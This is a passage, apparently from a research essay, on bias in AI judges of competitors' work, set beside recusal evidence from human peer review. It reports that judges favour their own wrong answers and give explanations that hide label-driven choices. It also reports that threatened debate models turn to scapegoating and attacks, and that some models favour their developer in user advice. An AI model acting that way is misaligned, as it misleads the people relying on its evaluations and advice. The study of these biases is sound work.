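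On the proofs, Claude chose the Claude Opus 3 label 37% of the time and the label of GPT-4o, the competitor's best-known model, 26% of the time, slightly more than an even share of 25%. The two smaller models, one of them Anthropic's, shared the remaining 37%. The judges' ratings of each model's capability didn't explain their preferences between Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o. The extra votes for Claude Opus 3 may therefore reflect some bias toward Anthropic as well as deference to a strong model, but they didn't push GPT-4o below an even share.

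In other cases, naming a competitor raised its score. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had seven judges score answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B and Sarvam M, an Indian model. The judges scored answers to 58 questions with and without the author's name, and no judge scored its own answers. On questions about the international contest over computer chips, naming Sarvam M raised its average score from two Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 32B, by 7.0 and 5.2 points. Naming DeepSeek raised its score from GPT OSS on questions of preference by 4.3 points. Mistral Large 3 lowered Sarvam M's score on political questions by 1.5 points when the name was shown, but the drop was not statistically significant.

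These results are weak evidence of either generosity or harshness. Some comparisons used fewer than ten questions, and the researchers tested many combinations of judge, candidate and topic without correcting for the number of tests. In the 36 comparisons covering the two broad question types, factual and subjective, chance should produce about two significant results. The researchers found three, and in all three naming the author raised the score. Across the 18 subjective comparisons, scores rose in ten and fell in eight. The paper's formula subtracts the named score from the anonymous one, so a positive gap would mean a decrease, but its text consistently describes positive gaps as increases. If the text is right, these results don't suggest that judges generally mark down competitors.

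### What could take the place of a stake

Even without money or a career at stake, a model could get something that works like those incentives from its prompt or training.

A model's identity may lead it to mark down rivals. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match each of a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war", with one of two model names. In its public chat app, GPT-4o matched 98% of the words in its own favor when the other name was Gemini. When the researchers used the same model through its API, the connection for other software, the figure was 53%, about chance.

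The API version of GPT-4o didn't reliably identify itself. When the researchers added a line to the prompt telling it that it was ChatGPT, the preference returned. When the line said it was Gemini, GPT-4o matched nearly every word in Gemini's favor. The same kind of preference appeared for Kingo, a model the researchers had made up, which rules out reputation as the cause. Gemini 2.0 Flash also followed its assigned identity, though its preference didn't fully shift to ChatGPT when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT.

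The assigned identity also affected ratings of products. GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot that ran on either GPT or Gemini.

| Identity given to GPT-4o | Safety rating, chatbot running on GPT | Safety rating, chatbot running on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

GPT-4o and Gemini favored the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons of job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. This is good evidence that a sense of "me" can bias a model's ratings, but not that models are hostile to rivals, because the product ratings have no baseline without an identity. GPT-4o rated Gemini 5.12 when told it was Gemini and 4.61 when told it was ChatGPT, so it could be favoring Gemini in the first case or penalizing it in the second. The word game can't separate these explanations either, because each good word assigned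 to one name is unavailable to the other.

Evaluators usually run judges through an API. GPT-4o may have partly lacked an identity that could bias its judgments there, but evaluators can't safely assume the same of newer models. When a user asked about investing in Anthropic, some of the Claude models that Betley and colleagues tested wrote in their reasoning that they worked for Anthropic and had a conflict of interest.

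Loyalty to a company could also substitute for a stake, but models differ too much for it to support a general rule. Betley and colleagues found that only Claude models favored their own company in answers to questions about an AI crash, the future of language models, and a job offer. In the job question, the user asked for research on whether interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make dull jobs more meaningful in 50% of its answers when the duller job was at Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic.

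Betley and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference between companies, which is plausible but untested. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values the company wants its models to have, discusses Anthropic's mission and commercial success. It also says Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users. OpenAI's equivalent document rules out treating the company's revenue as a goal in itself.

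A prompt can also create a stake by promising a reward or threatening a loss. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had leading models debate under neutral names such as "Agent A". They told the models that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. On social topics, a measure of boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery rose from 0.27 to 1.18.

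In one version of the debate, the models voted after each round for the worst contribution, so they were judging their own competitors, as the artists did in the exhibition game. The votes broadly matched the models' positions on a public leaderboard, so the models seem to have voted mainly on quality. But as the rounds passed, their explanations contained more scapegoating, which the researchers define as deliberately negative reviews meant to save the reviewer. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to human-style rivalry between AI judges, though the explanations don't show how many votes changed because of the threat of being voted worst.

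Models differ in whether they attack a competitor. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a game in which each choice changed the scores of the model and a peer. In one version, a model could take 4 points and give its peer 1, or lose a point to make its peer lose 6. Llama 4 Maverick increasingly chose options that hurt the peer, even when this lowered its own score, while Mistral Small 3.2 stuck to the choice it described as fair. The models were handing out points directly rather than judging anyone's work, so the game shows only that some will give up points to hold a competitor back.

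### Should a competitor's model step aside?

The evidence does not support recusing a judge merely because its developer competes with the candidate's. The clearest penalty, from the experiment by Chae and colleagues, fell on work by "another language model". That description fits a candidate's work equally well when the judge's developer has no competing product, so switching to such a judge would not remove the penalty. Nor would it remove the penalty for a weak reputation, which several judges apply, including Gemini's own judge in Gemini's case.

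Both penalties depend on what the judge is told about the author, so withholding that information is a more direct remedy than recusal. It also keeps competitors' models available as outside judges. If a judge still marks down a particular competitor when authorship is hidden, the evaluator has a reason to exclude that judge from that competitor's cases, but none of the experiments here demonstrates such a bias.

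The case for recusal is stronger when a judge has something to gain. An evaluator can avoid giving a judge that incentive by not telling it that it is competing with the candidates. Training is harder to control, because a developer that rewards a model for its rank on a leaderboard where models score each other may also teach it to mark down rivals. Margalit and colleagues suggest that such leaderboards may then need rules borrowed from human peer selection, such as dividing the models into groups so that the scores a model gives don't affect its own chances of ranking well.

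## Hiding who wrote the answer

Hiding who wrote an answer takes almost no effort and keeps every judge available, so the case for recusal depends on how much bias remains once the names are hidden. Scientific journals and conferences have tried the same safeguard with human reviewers for decades. In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote a paper, but authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither knows who the other is.

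### What names do to human reviewers

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared the two systems at a conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly split the reviewers into two halves and showed only one half the authors' names and institutions. Most of the 500 papers received two reviews from each half. The researchers then checked whether the reviewers who saw the names were kinder to papers from well-known sources than the blind reviewers' scores would predict.

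When reviewers could see who wrote a paper, the odds of a favorable review were 1.63 times as high if it had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it came from a top university, and 2.10 times as high if it came from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. For a paper that would otherwise have had a 25% chance of a favorable review, a multiplier of 2.10 raises that chance to about 41%. Some of the difference may be due to how reviewers chose papers. They bid for the ones they wanted, and those who could see the names bid more often for papers from top universities and companies.

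The statistical test also has a problem, which Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) explain in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*. The test measures a paper's quality by the blind reviewers' scores, but two blind reviewers of the same paper often disagreed (their scores had a correlation of only 0.38). Suppose company papers are better on average, and a company paper and a university paper get the same blind score. Because the scores are noisy, the company paper is probably a little better than its score suggests, and the university paper a little worse. A reviewer who ignores names will then tend to prefer the company paper, and the test will count this as bias.

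Stelmakh and colleagues show that under plausible conditions, the test can find bias at least half the time when none exists, although its designers set the limit for such errors at 5%. In their simulations, more data made the problem worse. They claim only that this test can't establish that the conference's reviewers were biased, not that the reviewers were unbiased.

Showing different reviewers the same paper under different names avoids this problem, because the paper's quality doesn't vary. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, did this with a finance paper that two of them had written. Vernon Smith was a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same university who had 42. The team kept the paper offline until the experiment ended, so reviewers couldn't look it up. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers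 to review it, and 534 sent in reports.

Some invitations named an author, which affected who agreed to review. The cleanest comparison therefore uses the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so any name they saw was on the paper itself.

| Name on the paper | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
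| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 26 percentage points, and Inoua's raised it by 17. The names even changed how well reviewers thought the data supported the conclusions. This is strong evidence that a name can change a verdict, but it comes from a single paper and an extreme contrast between authors. Smaller differences in status may matter much less. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts, varied the authors' country and university, and found only weak evidence of bias.

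Hiding names doesn't make reviews reliable either. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* compared single-blind and double-blind review on 530 conference submissions. Single-blind reviews favored senior coauthors, but only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, partly because both were noisy. *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (Information Matters, 2022) describes a study in which double-blind review reduced prestige bias less than the researchers had hoped, and reviewers disagreed more when they couldn't see the names. The added disagreement isn't necessarily bad, because names give all reviewers the same hint, which can make them agree even when they're wrong.

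Blinding also fails if reviewers can work out who the author is. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified who wrote anonymous papers 40% to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier papers. Human reviewers may be much worse at this. Tomkins and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published papers, with invented authors and institutions, to the journals that had published them. Only 3 of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmission. Nine papers went through full review, and the journals rejected eight of them.

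### Naming the models barely changes self-preference

Ansari and colleagues tested blinding on AI judges by repeating their medical rankings for 200 of the 620 questions, this time with each answer labeled with its model's name. The same eight judges ranked the same answers, which gave 1,600 new judgments to compare with the blind ones.

Judges favored their own answers slightly more when the names were hidden. They ranked their own answers 1.24 places higher than the other judges did with the names hidden, and 1.15 places higher with the names shown, a difference of 0.094 places (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.148). GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge with the largest bias, ranked its own answers 2.98 places higher without names and 2.90 with them. The blind prompt also told the judges not to work out which model had written an answer, but the bias remained.

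This seems to conflict with the experiments in which labels changed verdicts substantially. One reason for the difference is how Ansari and colleagues measure bias. Answer Rank Bias compares judges with one another, so it can't detect an effect that all the judges share. Suppose a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fifth on average, giving a bias of 2. If a famous name then raises the answer one place with every judge, those ranks become second and fourth. The bias is still 2, even though the answer has risen in the overall ranking.

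So the result is evidence about self-preference, but it is very little evidence about reputation, such as the penalty that several judges gave to posts carrying Gemini's name in the experiment by Saraf and colleagues. Reputation may explain part of the small decrease. Claude Opus 5 already put its own answers first almost every time, so seeing its name could hardly raise them further. If the name made the other judges rank those answers higher, the gap between Opus's ranking and theirs would shrink. Opus's gap did shrink, by 0.11 places, and it was the only judge whose change remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

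The labels also differed. Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was "your own", while Ansari and colleagues showed them the names of the models. A judge can use a name to favor itself only if it recognizes the name as its own. The selections also had no writing style to recognize, whereas medical answers contain many stylistic clues.

One small experiment found the opposite pattern from the medical rankings. In *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Kothari and Gupta (2025) had GPT-4o compare answers from a GPT-4 model with answers from small models they had trained. When GPT-4o judged blind, it gave the GPT-4 answers only a few more wins than a Claude judge did. When the researchers told it which answers came from GPT-4, the small models' win rate fell by 13 points.

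They attribute the drop to self-preference, but reputation could also explain it, because GPT-4 is far better known than a small custom model. They could have checked by telling Claude the names too, but Claude only judged blind. The judge also saw a reference answer written by GPT-4, which may have led it to favor similar answers in both rounds.

Authorship can influence a verdict through the label naming the author or through the text itself, and the relative strength of the two varies by task. Hiding the label removes only the first influence.

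### Can models recognize their own text?

If a judge can tell which answer it wrote, removing its name accomplishes little. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024) proposed that self-preference arises partly because judges recognize their own text and favor it for being theirs. Alternatively, a judge may reward the phrasing and arguments it would use itself, without knowing who wrote them. The familiarity account is one version of this explanation.

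Whether blinding works depends on why the judge is biased. If the judge favors an answer because it recognizes which model wrote it, disguising the text well enough should remove the bias. If it favors certain features of the text, a disguise will help only when it changes those features.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested the recognition account with multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason for it. A judge then saw its own answer next to another model's, once in each order, and picked the one it considered better. The researchers kept only the cases in which one answer was right, the other was wrong, and the judge picked the same answer in both orders.

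In a separate prompt, the judge was asked which of the two answers it had written. Across 6,669 cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong, recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63. This fits the idea that judges favor their own answers because they recognize them, but a judge that has to guess which answer it wrote may instead choose the one it agrees with.

Results for four further judges also suggest that recognition doesn't fully explain self-preference. Mistral Small correctly identified its own answers only 8% of the time, much worse than random guessing, yet it preferred its own answer 73% of the time when that answer was wrong. GPT-OSS 20B identified its own answers 76% of the time and preferred its own wrong answers at almost the same rate as Mistral Small, 72%. Recognition is therefore unlikely to explain Mistral Small's preference, unless the model recognizes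 more of its answers than it reports.

### Disguising the text

Mahbub and Feng then tried to make the judge's own answers harder to recognize. They had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, leaving alone very common words and words that appeared in the question. Even with the two versions side by side, the researchers couldn't tell which was the original.

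| Judge | Recognizes its own answer, original | Recognizes its own answer, two words changed | Prefers its own wrong answer, original | Prefers its own wrong answer, two words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 73.2% | 66.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 71.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% | 72.9% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.1% |

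The figures come from Mahbub and Feng, who report the last two columns as the judge's accuracy when its own answer is wrong. Harmful self-preference fell for all four judges, by 3 to 7 percentage points. That is a notable effect for a two-word change, but most of the harmful self-preference remained. The largest fall was for Mistral Small, which hardly ever recognized its own answers even before the change.

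Mahbub and Feng found little sign that the changes had made the answers worse, which would also have made a judge less likely to choose them. Thirty human annotators made 2,500 comparisons and showed no preference between the original and altered versions, and judges reacted less to the changes when the answers came from other models. However, the disguise can also make a judge less willing to pick its own answer when that answer is right. DeepSeek-V3 caught more of its own mistakes after the change, but its overall accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points. Six of the nine judges became more accurate overall.

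A similar test with computer code gives another reason to doubt that recognition alone explains why judges favor their own answers. The researchers had a model rewrite the judge's programs in a different style and checked that they still produced the same output. After the rewrite, when Llama 3.3 70B's own program was wrong, it chose the competitor's correct program more often against five of six models, and no less often against the sixth. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy rose from 23% to 55%. But its ability to recognize its own code in that comparison was already poor and didn't fall, at 13.6% before the rewrite and 14.3% after. The rewrite may have helped by removing a style that Llama favored, whether or not it recognized the style as its own. The samples appear to be small, so the percentages are rough.

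Mahbub and Feng found that trying to remove every difference in style increased harmful self-preference, even though changing two words can help. They had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer so that both answers sounded like the judge. Judges also identified their own answers more often.

The researchers' explanation is that the judge had only the content to go on. Suppose the question is why a character leaves home, and the judge has answered that she is afraid, while the correct answer is that she is in debt. Once both answers have the same style, the judge picks fear because it still judges that answer correct. If asked which answer it wrote, it can also pick the one it judges correct. Paraphrasing could also have weakened the other model's argument, which would exaggerate the increase.

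Style still matters to some judges when it conflicts with belief. In another test, Mahbub and Feng paired the judge's chosen option with the other model's reasoning, and the other model's option with the judge's reasoning. The three stronger models accepted the other model's correct option more often when they had written the argument for it. The two weaker models kept their own wrong option more often when another model had argued for it.

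No disguise can remove the influence of shared belief without also changing what the answer claims. An evaluator wouldn't want to remove that influence entirely, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own view of what is true. Much of what remains after the disguise may therefore be ordinary error, which Mahbub and Feng, unlike Roytburg and colleagues, don't subtract.

### Judges rarely mention the label

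Two studies suggest that an evaluator who can't hide the names usually couldn't detect their influence by reading the judge's explanations.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labeled each text with an invented source, such as a human author, a language model or an unknown source, and then swapped the labels within each pair. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labeled as an expert's and the second as from an unknown source, but 44% of the time when the labels were reversed, a shift of 18 percentage points. Across all the source labels, the shifts ranged from 3 to 22 points. Both judges tended to prefer texts labeled as written by a human to those labeled as written by a language model.

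The judges also had to give a short reason for each choice. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and never mentioned the label.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label. Swapping the labels "human" and "language model" on the stories shifted the verdicts by 7 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 45 points (Gemma 3 27B). The judges mentioned these source labels in at most 2% of their explanations. Swapping the dates 2025 and 1950 on the stories shifted Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts by 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates.

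Some judges did mention other labels in their explanations, but these mentions weren't a reliable sign of influence. Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations for the everyday questions but in only 13% for the stories, where that label shifted its verdicts by 74 points. It mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for the everyday questions, though that label had almost no effect on its choices there.

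These judges are mostly older models, and their explanations were brief. A newer model's longer chain of reasoning might reveal more. But swapping the labels tests their influence without relying on the judge's explanation, and removing the labels prevents the problem.

### Proving that a test was blind

Readers of a leaderboard have to trust the evaluator's claim that the judges didn't know who wrote the answers. Pardasani and Singh propose a method that would let outsiders check part of this claim. It relies on a hash, a short code computed from data. Anyone who has the data can compute the same code, but nobody can feasibly work backward from the code to the data, and changing the data changes the code.

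The method works as follows:

1. The judge receives an answer without the author's name and decides on a score.
2. It combines the score with a secret random number, called a salt, and publishes the hash of the two.
3. The candidate's identity becomes public.
4. The judge publishes the score and the salt.
5. Anyone can recompute the hash. If it matches the published one, the score hasn't changed since step 2.

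The salt is necessary because there are so few possible scores. Without it, anyone could hash every score from 1 to 10 and see which one matched the hash the judge published. Pardasani and Singh store the hashes on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, and have a program there check the match. A trusted outside party could also keep the time-stamped hashes.

This proves that the judge chose its score before the author was publicly announced, but not that the judge didn't know who the author was, because the evaluator could have passed on the name in private. An evaluator who controls the judge could also run it several times and commit to the score they like best. Pardasani and Singh suggest adding trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer that can show outsiders which program ran. They also acknowledge that a judge might infer the author from the writing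 style, which no record of the scores can rule out.

The method is most useful against an evaluator who might adjust scores after seeing whose they are. This is a concern when a company uses its own model to grade its own products. But a judge that favors its own style without adjusting any scores afterward would still pass every check.

### What carries over from human review

Hiding names protects against the influence of reputation in both human and AI judges, but it is easier to do properly with AI. A human reviewer may have heard the author present the work or may look it up online. If an AI judge has no web access, the evaluator controls everything it sees during the test and can remove any mention of the model that wrote the answer. The effect of names is also easier to measure with AI. Huber and colleagues needed hundreds of reviewers because a person who reviews the same paper twice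 is influenced by the first reading, but an evaluator can show one AI judge the same answer with and without the name in separate sessions.

Blinding can make recusal harder in human review, because reviewers who don't know the author may not realize they have a conflict. The American Economic Association gave this as one of its reasons for ending double-blind review in 2011, according to Tomkins and colleagues. At their own conference, 47 of 121 blind reviewers had a recorded conflict of interest, compared with 59 of 121 reviewers who could see the names, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This problem largely disappears with AI judges, because whoever runs the evaluation knows which model wrote each answer and can exclude a related judge without telling any judge who wrote what.

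Blind review assumes that a reviewer who doesn't know the author's name has no special tie to the work. This is reasonable for human reviewers, who almost never receive their own papers, but it doesn't carry over to AI judges, which often evaluate their own answers. If an editor sent an author their own paper with the name removed, nobody would consider the review independent, even if the author had forgotten writing it, because they would still find the arguments convincing and overlook the same mistakes. An AI judge evaluating its own answer has the same problem, and so, to a lesser extent, does a judge from the same model family.

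The third premise of the case for recusal therefore holds for bias that comes from the text but not for bias that comes from the label. When judges rank open-ended answers, blinding is worth doing but doesn't make a model a fair judge of its own work. Mahbub and Feng reach a similar conclusion from their attempts to disguise authorship, and recommend excluding the model under evaluation from the judges and using a majority vote among several others.

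## Recusal in peer review and expert committees

When a judge's bias comes from the text itself, blinding leaves much of it in place, so an evaluator may have to exclude the judge instead. Research funders and drug regulators have long excluded experts with conflicts of interest, and several studies have examined the benefits and drawbacks of doing so.

### Which ties disqualify an expert

The standard policy is to recuse only the people closest to an applicant, such as dissertation advisors and co-authors, according to *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018). *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) describes a rule of this kind on grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where an applicant's co-authors, advisors, advisees and colleagues could neither discuss the application nor vote on it. The rule did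 not cover reviewers who only worked on the same subject, although Li notes that such a reviewer might see the applicant as a competitor.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs. Its conflict rules concern money, and they count financial ties to a rival company. About 28% of the experts at 221 drug meetings had a financial conflict within the preceding year, either with the company concerned or with a maker of competing products, according to the medical journal CMAJ. But conflicts seldom led to recusal. HealthDay's *FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest Assessed* reports that 73% of these meetings, held between 2001 and 2004, included at least one voter who had disclosed a conflict, while only 1% of committee members stood aside. For most of that period, the FDA had guidance on what members should disclose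 at meetings about particular products.

So the NIH excluded friends and kept rivals, while the FDA treated ties to either side as conflicts and excluded almost nobody.

### When one committee member stands aside

A Swedish study suggests that recusing one person may not be enough. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) examined 114 applications for 20 postdoctoral fellowships at the Swedish Medical Research Council. The council refused to release the reviewers' scores until a court ruled that they were official documents.

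Five committee members scored each applicant from 0 to 4 on scientific competence, the relevance of the proposal and the quality of its methods. The council multiplied each reviewer's three scores and averaged the results. About one applicant in eight had a tie to a committee member, and the rules barred that member from scoring them. Members reported these ties themselves (Sandstrom, 2011).

Wennerås and Wold compared competence marks with each applicant's publication record, weighting every paper by its journal's impact factor, the average number of citations a paper in that journal receives in a year. They also adjusted for gender, field, university and several other factors. Applicants with a tie scored 0.22 points higher than equally productive applicants of the same gender without one. Each extra impact point added 0.0033 points to the competence score, so an applicant without a tie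 needed about 0.22 / 0.0033 = 67 more impact points to make up the difference (95% confidence interval 29 to 105). The average applicant had 40 impact points in total.

For an applicant with typical marks on the other two criteria, an extra 0.22 points for competence adds about 1.4 points to the final score, which averaged about 15.5. That is enough to matter when almost six applicants compete for each fellowship.

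Wennerås and Wold conclude that the "neutral" members made up for their colleague's absence by raising their own scores. This is plausible, but only about 14 applicants had ties to a committee member, and impact factors measure journals better than they measure papers. Applicants from well-connected laboratories may have been stronger in ways that their publication lists did not show. The study also did not compare this committee with one that let members vote on applicants they had ties to. Recusal may therefore have removed some of the favoritism and left the 0.22 points.

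The result held up in a later round of the same competition. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues, Sandström and Hällsten (2008) used the same definition of a conflict and found a 15% bonus for applicants with ties to reviewers.

If the bonus was favoritism, it came from committee members who had no declared tie to the applicant but were connected to the recused member. They may have wanted to please a colleague they would meet again, or trusted that colleague's choice of protégés. Recusal removes one vote but doesn't stop these relationships from influencing the others. To prevent that, a funder would have to send the application to a different committee.

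### What a committee loses

Excluding people with ties also removes people who know the subject. In a study of the NIH, Li estimates how much this matters, using a model in which a committee relies on a reviewer's advice.

Suppose a committee should fund any application with an expected quality above a threshold U. A reviewer recommends unrelated work when they expect its quality to exceed U. They benefit personally when work related to their own is funded, so they recommend it when they expect its quality to exceed U − B, where B is their bias. If U is 70 and B is 3, a related application worth 68 gets a recommendation it doesn't deserve, and the committee can't distinguish it from one worth 80 because both get the same recommendation. But the reviewer also judges related work more precisely than an outsider, who might rate an application worth 80 at 65, or one worth 60 at 75. The committee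 therefore does better to listen to the reviewer's advice on related work while the bias is small, and to ignore it once the bias is large enough.

Bias and expertise leave different patterns in the decisions. Bias raises the chance of funding for good and bad related applications alike. Expertise raises it for the good ones and lowers it for the bad ones. In simplified form, Li's regression is

funded = a₀ + a₁·R + a₂·(Q × R) + a₃·Q + controls

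where Q is the quality of the application and R is how closely the applicant is related to the committee. The coefficient a₁ captures bias, because it applies whatever the quality. The coefficient a₂ captures expertise, because it shows how much more strongly quality affects the decision when the applicant is related.

Both variables were hard to measure. Li needed to measure the quality of rejected applications as well as funded ones. Applicants for these large grants usually describe research they have almost finished, so she searched for papers by the applicant on the same topic, published within a year of the review, and counted their later citations. The grant money would have arrived too late to affect these papers. She classed an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. This is harder for applicants to manipulate than a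 measure based on whether they had cited the reviewer.

Good scientists get more citations from everyone, so Li could not simply compare applicants whom reviewers had cited with those they had not. Instead, she compared citations from two kinds of NIH committee members. Permanent members serve for four years and do most of the initial assessments, while temporary members handle one or two applications each. Both kinds of members had similar publication records. An applicant cited by two permanent members has the same standing with the committee as an applicant cited by one permanent and one temporary member, but has more influential connections.

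Across 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005, reviewers favored work in their own area. In the 2013 draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%. Teplitskiy and colleagues report that the published article gives 2.2%. These are relative increases, so with an average success rate of 21.4%, each amounts to less than one percentage point. The draft equates its figure with the effect of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality, which shows that quality itself only weakly affected the decisions.

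The same reviewers were better judges of that work. The link between quality and funding was over 50% stronger for applicants related to at least one permanent member. Li calculated that if the committees had treated related applicants as unrelated, removing both the favoritism and the extra knowledge, the research that the NIH funded would have been 2% to 3% worse, measured by later publications and citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly" outweigh the harm from bias.

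This evidence bears on the premise that exclusion does more good than harm, but only for some kinds of tie. The study shows that extending recusal to everyone who works in the applicant's area would probably have made the decisions slightly worse. It doesn't show that co-authors, advisors and colleagues should be allowed back, because the NIH had already excluded them. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since researchers in a fashionable field can cite each other heavily.

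Considerations other than average quality also matter. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warned that a field that looks like an "old boys club" may put off minority students or students from rural institutions. A funder might reasonably accept a small loss in citations to avoid that.

### Would the votes have changed?

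On a committee that votes, we can estimate the effect of recusal more directly by removing the conflicted votes and recounting. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, a 2006 Public Citizen study by Lurie and colleagues, did this for the FDA's drug committees. Without the conflicted voters, the margins would have been less favorable to the drug at most meetings, but the result would not have changed at any.

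The bias they found was small. People with any conflict were about 10% more likely to favor the drug (a relative risk of 1.1). The researchers wrote that "such a level of bias would never be tolerated in a jury" (quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2006). But a bias of that size seldom decides a vote. On a 12-member committee where members without conflicts favor a drug 60% of the time, conflicted members would favor it 66% of the time. If 28% of the members have conflicts, their bias adds an average of only 0.2 votes.

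Removing votes afterward can't undo what the conflicted members said during the discussion, so the recount may understate their influence. It also doesn't account for who would have taken their places. Still, the results suggest that a committee can contain many small conflicts and reach the same decisions if most votes aren't close.

Counting all conflicts together may also hide a larger effect, because a tie to the drug's maker and a tie to its competitor could bias votes in opposite directions. Pham-Kanter separated the two kinds of tie in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), using the votes and reported interests of 1,379 committee members. Members with a financial interest only in the company seeking approval were more likely to vote for its drug than members with no ties. Those with ties to both the company and its competitors did not seem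 to vote differently from members with no ties, according to a summary by the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016).

Members with ties to several companies may have shown no detectable bias because their loyalties cancel out. Or the experts every company wants to hire may be the most respected ones, who are free to displease any single client. The study did not assign ties at random, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations, and the group may still have a small bias that went undetected. Even so, a rule that excludes people by their number of ties would remove some of the members whose votes looked neutral. A better rule would depend on whether a member's ties all favor the same side.

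### When authors choose whom to exclude

Some journals let authors name people who should not review their paper. This is recusal at the request of the person under review, who may know about a feud that no official record would show.

Authors seem to know who will treat them well. Until 2014, the journal PLOS ONE let authors suggest reviewers, and Teplitskiy and colleagues compared the suggestions with records of who had published with whom. Authors had suggested more than half of the reviewers who were their past co-authors, and a smaller share of more distant reviewers. Authors who can predict a friendly review can probably predict a hostile one too.

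A reviewer can be hostile for good reasons, so a higher acceptance rate after exclusions doesn't show that the excluded reviewers were unfair. Suppose a journal accepts 60% of the papers whose authors excluded a reviewer and 50% of the rest. The excluded reviewers may have been unfair rivals. They may also have been the people most likely to notice a flaw in the method, in which case the journal is accepting more bad papers. Or the exclusions may have had no effect, and the gap may exist because experienced authors write better papers and also know their field's quarrels, so they exclude reviewers more often.

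The acceptance rate is the same in all three cases. To distinguish them, an editor could get a report from the excluded reviewer, leave it out of the decision, and have an independent expert check whether its objections are correct. Without such a check, a request for exclusion is a reason to look for a conflict but doesn't prove that one exists. For the same reason, it would be unwise to let the developer of an AI model veto judges just because they give low scores.

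### Friends and schools of thought

Rules about personal ties assume that reviewers favor people they know because they know them. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this on 7,981 neuroscience papers submitted to PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012. They measured the distance between reviewers and authors by co-authorship. A past co-author is at distance 1, a co-author's co-author at distance 2, and everyone else at distance 3 or more.

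The researchers compared different reviewers of the same paper. On a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), an author's past co-authors scored it 0.14 points higher than reviewers two co-authorship links away and 0.23 points higher than those further away. The predicted chance of recommending rejection was 7.1% for a past co-author and 20.4% for the most distant reviewers.

At least three things could explain this. One is nepotism, or helping someone for personal reasons. Another is shared taste, or finding the same topics interesting or important. A third is a shared school of thought, or holding the same views about which methods and assumptions are sound. Neuroscientists, for example, disagree about how far findings in mice apply to people and whether studying single neurons can explain what networks of neurons do.

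PLOS ONE was a good place to separate these explanations. It asked reviewers to judge only whether the science was valid, which should reduce the role of taste. It also accepted about 70% of submissions and had no space limit, so a favor was worth less than at a more selective journal. Reviewers still showed favoritism, and they agreed with one another barely more than reviewers at conventional journals did. Their reliability was 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

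The researchers' best argument is that reviewers at distance 2 have little to gain from helping a co-author's co-author, yet they scored papers about 0.09 points higher than more distant reviewers did. A shared school of thought explains this better than nepotism does, because people who work together tend to hold similar views, and so do their other collaborators.

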